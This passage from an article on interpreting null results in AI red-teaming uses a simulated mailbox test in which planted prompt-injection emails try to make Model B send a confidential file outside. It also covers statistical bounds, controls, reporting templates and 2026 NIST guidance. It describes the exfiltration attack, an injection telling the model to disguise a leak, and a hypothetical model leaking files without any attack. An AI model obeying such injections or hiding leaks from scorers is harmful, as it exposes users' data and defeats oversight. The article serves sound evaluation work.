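Suppose B leaks nothing, A leaks on 176 of the 220 wordings, and neither model leaks on the harmless emails. In the rehearsals, B sends the file all 60 times and the program detects 58 of the sends.

| | First test | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks on B under attack | 0 of 50 runs (5 wordings) | 0 of 440 runs (220 wordings) |
| Exact bound if all runs were independent | 5.8% | 0.68% |
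| Bound with each wording as one attempt | 45% | 1.4% |
| The same, allowing for missed leaks | Unknown | 1.9% |
| Leaks on B without an attack | Not tested | 0 of 220 |
| Leaks on A under attack | Not tested | 176 of 220 (80%) |
| Leaks on A without an attack | Not tested | 0 of 220 |
| User tasks B completed, harmless and attack emails | Not measured | 92% and 90% |

The 1.9% combines two limits, each with a 2.5% chance of error. The recorded success rate is at most 1.66%, and the program catches at least 88.5% of leaks, so the true rate is at most 1.66%/0.885, or about 1.9%. This assumes that leaks under attack are no harder to spot than the rehearsed ones, which would be false if an injection told B to disguise the file.

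B never leaked on harmless emails, so there are no baseline leaks to subtract. The increase caused by the attack cannot exceed the leak rate under attack, so 1.9 percentage points is also an upper limit on the attack's effect.

The team can now publish:

> The testers drew 220 prompt injections at random from a pool of 2,000 and tried each one twice on Model B. None caused it to send a dummy file to an outside address. With 95% confidence, at most 1.9% of the pool would do so in this simulated mailbox, which is below the 3% limit set before the test. The same injections worked on Model A in 80% of cases. The testers did not adapt them to Model B.

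"Model B resists prompt injection" is still too strong. A rate of 1.9% would mean that as many as 37 wordings in the pool work, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker who tried 15 wordings from the pool, twice each, could have up to a 25% chance of success. The 1.9% also doesn't cover wordings that someone develops on B itself.

### What it takes to claim "no meaningful effect"

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the attack has no effect, and a small test can rarely reject that assumption. Equivalence testing instead starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the tolerable limit, so the testers have to produce evidence that it is smaller.

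For the mailbox, the team starts by assuming that at least 3% of the pool works on B. If the rate were exactly 3% and the scorer perfect, the chance of 220 failures would be 0.97²²⁰, or 0.12%, so the team can reject the assumption. At that rate, five wordings would all fail 86% of the time. Even if the first test's 50 runs had used 50 different wordings, they would all have failed 22% of the time, so the first design could not have supported the claim.

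Bowyer and colleagues point out that a significance test and a confidence interval are two forms of the same calculation. That holds here too, and the interval is easier to explain. The team may claim "no meaningful effect" only if the upper limit on the effect lies below the tolerable rate it set in advance. A safety claim needs only this upper limit. A full equivalence test also checks a lower limit, because it is meant for comparisons where a difference in either direction matters, such as between a new drug and an old one.

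### When the positive control fails

Now suppose that neither A nor B leaks on any of the 220 wordings. The rehearsals went well and the logs show that the emails arrived, so a broken mailbox is unlikely. The wordings are probably too weak, or A's developer has changed the model since the team last broke it.

The 1.9% bound on how often wordings from this pool work on B is still correct. It requires a random sample, a working mailbox and a reliable scorer, but not a vulnerable reference model. However, a reader can now learn very little about B from it, because these attacks may not work on any model.

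> None of 220 prompt injections caused Model B to send the dummy file to an outside address. The same injections also failed on Model A, which the testers had expected to be vulnerable, so this test cannot show whether Model B resists attacks that work elsewhere.

The team may not write that B met the 3% limit, because the plan allowed that claim only if A leaked. It also should not replace the pool and run again without saying so. It can write stronger wordings and a new plan, test the wordings on A first, and report both tests. If it tries out new wordings on B while writing them, it has to keep those wordings out of the final sample.

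### When harmless emails also trigger the scorer

In a third version of the results, A behaves as expected, but the program flags B on 9 of the 220 attack wordings and on 7 of the 220 harmless emails. Under the plan, two people then read the 16 flagged cases without knowing which arm they came from.

If B only mentioned the file's name each time, the confirmed count is 0 of 220, and the team can make its original claim and report the false alarms with it. But suppose B sent the file in all 16 cases, because some user tasks involved sharing documents and it picked the wrong one. The success rate under attack is then 4.1%, and the claim of a rate below 3% fails, whatever caused the leaks.

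The team cannot conclude that the attack made no difference. The two rates differ by only 0.9 points, which is not significant by Fisher's test, but the one-sided 95% upper limit from Newcombe's method is an increase of 4.1 points. If the plan had also set 3 points as the largest tolerable increase, the result would not have ruled out a larger one. With leak rates this high, the team would need roughly 480 wordings per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point increase when the attack truly has no effect.

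> Model B sent the dummy file to an outside address after 9 of 220 attack emails and 7 of 220 harmless ones, so it sometimes leaks confidential files in this mailbox even without an attack. The test found no clear evidence that the attack increased leaks, but it does not rule out an increase of up to 4.1 percentage points.

The stronger sentence, "the attack had no effect on Model B", is not justified, and it would distract from the more urgent problem that B leaks files when nobody is attacking it.

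### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a template for reporting null results, with 22 entries for each harm category and model. The table groups the entries by how easily a tester can supply them and shows them filled in for the version of the mailbox test in which the controls worked.

| Entries | In the mailbox test |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model, attack procedure, trial unit, number of trials, number of successes, responses per prompt, exact upper bound | Confidential file sent outside after a planted email; static attacks; one wording; 220; 0; 2; 1.4% |
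| Smallest effect the test should detect, power to detect it, required strength of evidence | A rate of 3%; more than 95%; odds multiplied by 0.01 or less |
| Correlation between related attempts, effective sample size, bound adjusted for clustering | Assumed to be 1; 220; 1.4% |
| Success rate on vulnerable targets, success rate on acceptable ones, evidence per trial, likelihood ratio | 80% on A; unknown; the last two depend on both rates |
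| Similarity of test inputs to real use, consistency across rewordings, success of new kinds of attack | Not measured |
| Whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark | No, at a rate of 3% |
| Strongest claim the design supports | At most 1.9% of the pool works on B |

Readers cannot calculate anything without the first row, and a tester who has just finished the work knows every item in it. The second row takes some thought but no extra measurement, provided the team filled it in beforehand.

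The correlation is harder to report because it can't be estimated from a null result. Kaur asks testers to estimate it from the run or give an upper bound, so the safe entry is an upper bound of 1. Generalised estimating equations, one of the two methods suggested for the adjusted bound, fail when there are no successes, as do clustered standard errors.

The success rates on vulnerable and acceptable targets are the hardest to estimate, as Kaur acknowledges, and careless choices can make a result look much stronger than it is. If the team takes A's 80% as the rate for any vulnerable model and zero as the rate for an acceptable one, 220 failures multiply the odds that B is vulnerable by 0.2²²⁰, a decimal point followed by more than 150 zeros. This shows only that B is less vulnerable than A, which was already clear after the first few failures. To learn whether B's rate might be 3%, the team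 has to use 3% as the rate for a vulnerable model. Compared with an acceptable rate of 0.3%, the odds then fall by a factor of about 420. Compared with 1.5%, which follows Kaur's convention that an acceptable model has half the risk, they fall by a factor of only 29. The plan required a hundredfold change, which would take 301 wordings at these rates.

Laboratories already hold the counts the template needs, but not all the data, as Kaur claims. Measuring consistency across rewordings and success with new kinds of attack would require further experiments. A developer that reports on ten harm categories for three models would have 660 entries to fill in. The template also has no entry for the scorer's error rates, the benign arm, excluded runs or the stopping rule, any of which can change how a zero should be interpreted. A shorter list would probably do more good if developers used it. It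 would contain the first row of the table, the results of both kinds of control, the scorer's sensitivity, and the number of any exclusions and the reasons for them. The full template makes more sense when a release decision depends on the result.

### Official guidance from 2026

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January. The guide covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. NIST notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

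The draft shares Kaur's principle that a claim should go no further than the test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft calls for qualified claims and for either confidence intervals or standard errors. The choice between those two hardly matters for most benchmark scores, but it matters for a null result because the usual standard error is then zero.

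Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment. It asks for more attention to repeated runs, and the researchers ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. Five runs per task are sensible for measuring how consistent an agent is, but 220 wordings with two runs each are better for testing the mailbox claim. The comment also asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, and it supports the draft's suggestion to release transcripts. Transcripts are particularly useful for a null result, because outsiders can look for leaks that the scorer missed. A developer may have to withhold transcripts containing attacks that work on other models.

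The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document builds on the draft. It explicitly excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, so it does not directly address what a failed attack shows, but two of its recommendations are useful for adversarial tests. The first is that evaluators who revise a protocol should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would expose a team that kept adjusting its test until attacks stopped succeeding. The second is that evaluators should make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities before concluding that it lacks them, much as a tester should try strong attacks before concluding that none work.

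The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, but this advice needs a change before it suits a null result. If B never leaks, a representative sample of its transcripts contains no leaks, so the check can reveal false alarms but not how many leaks the scoring program would miss. The mailbox team tests for misses with its 60 rehearsals, which give the program real transfers to find.
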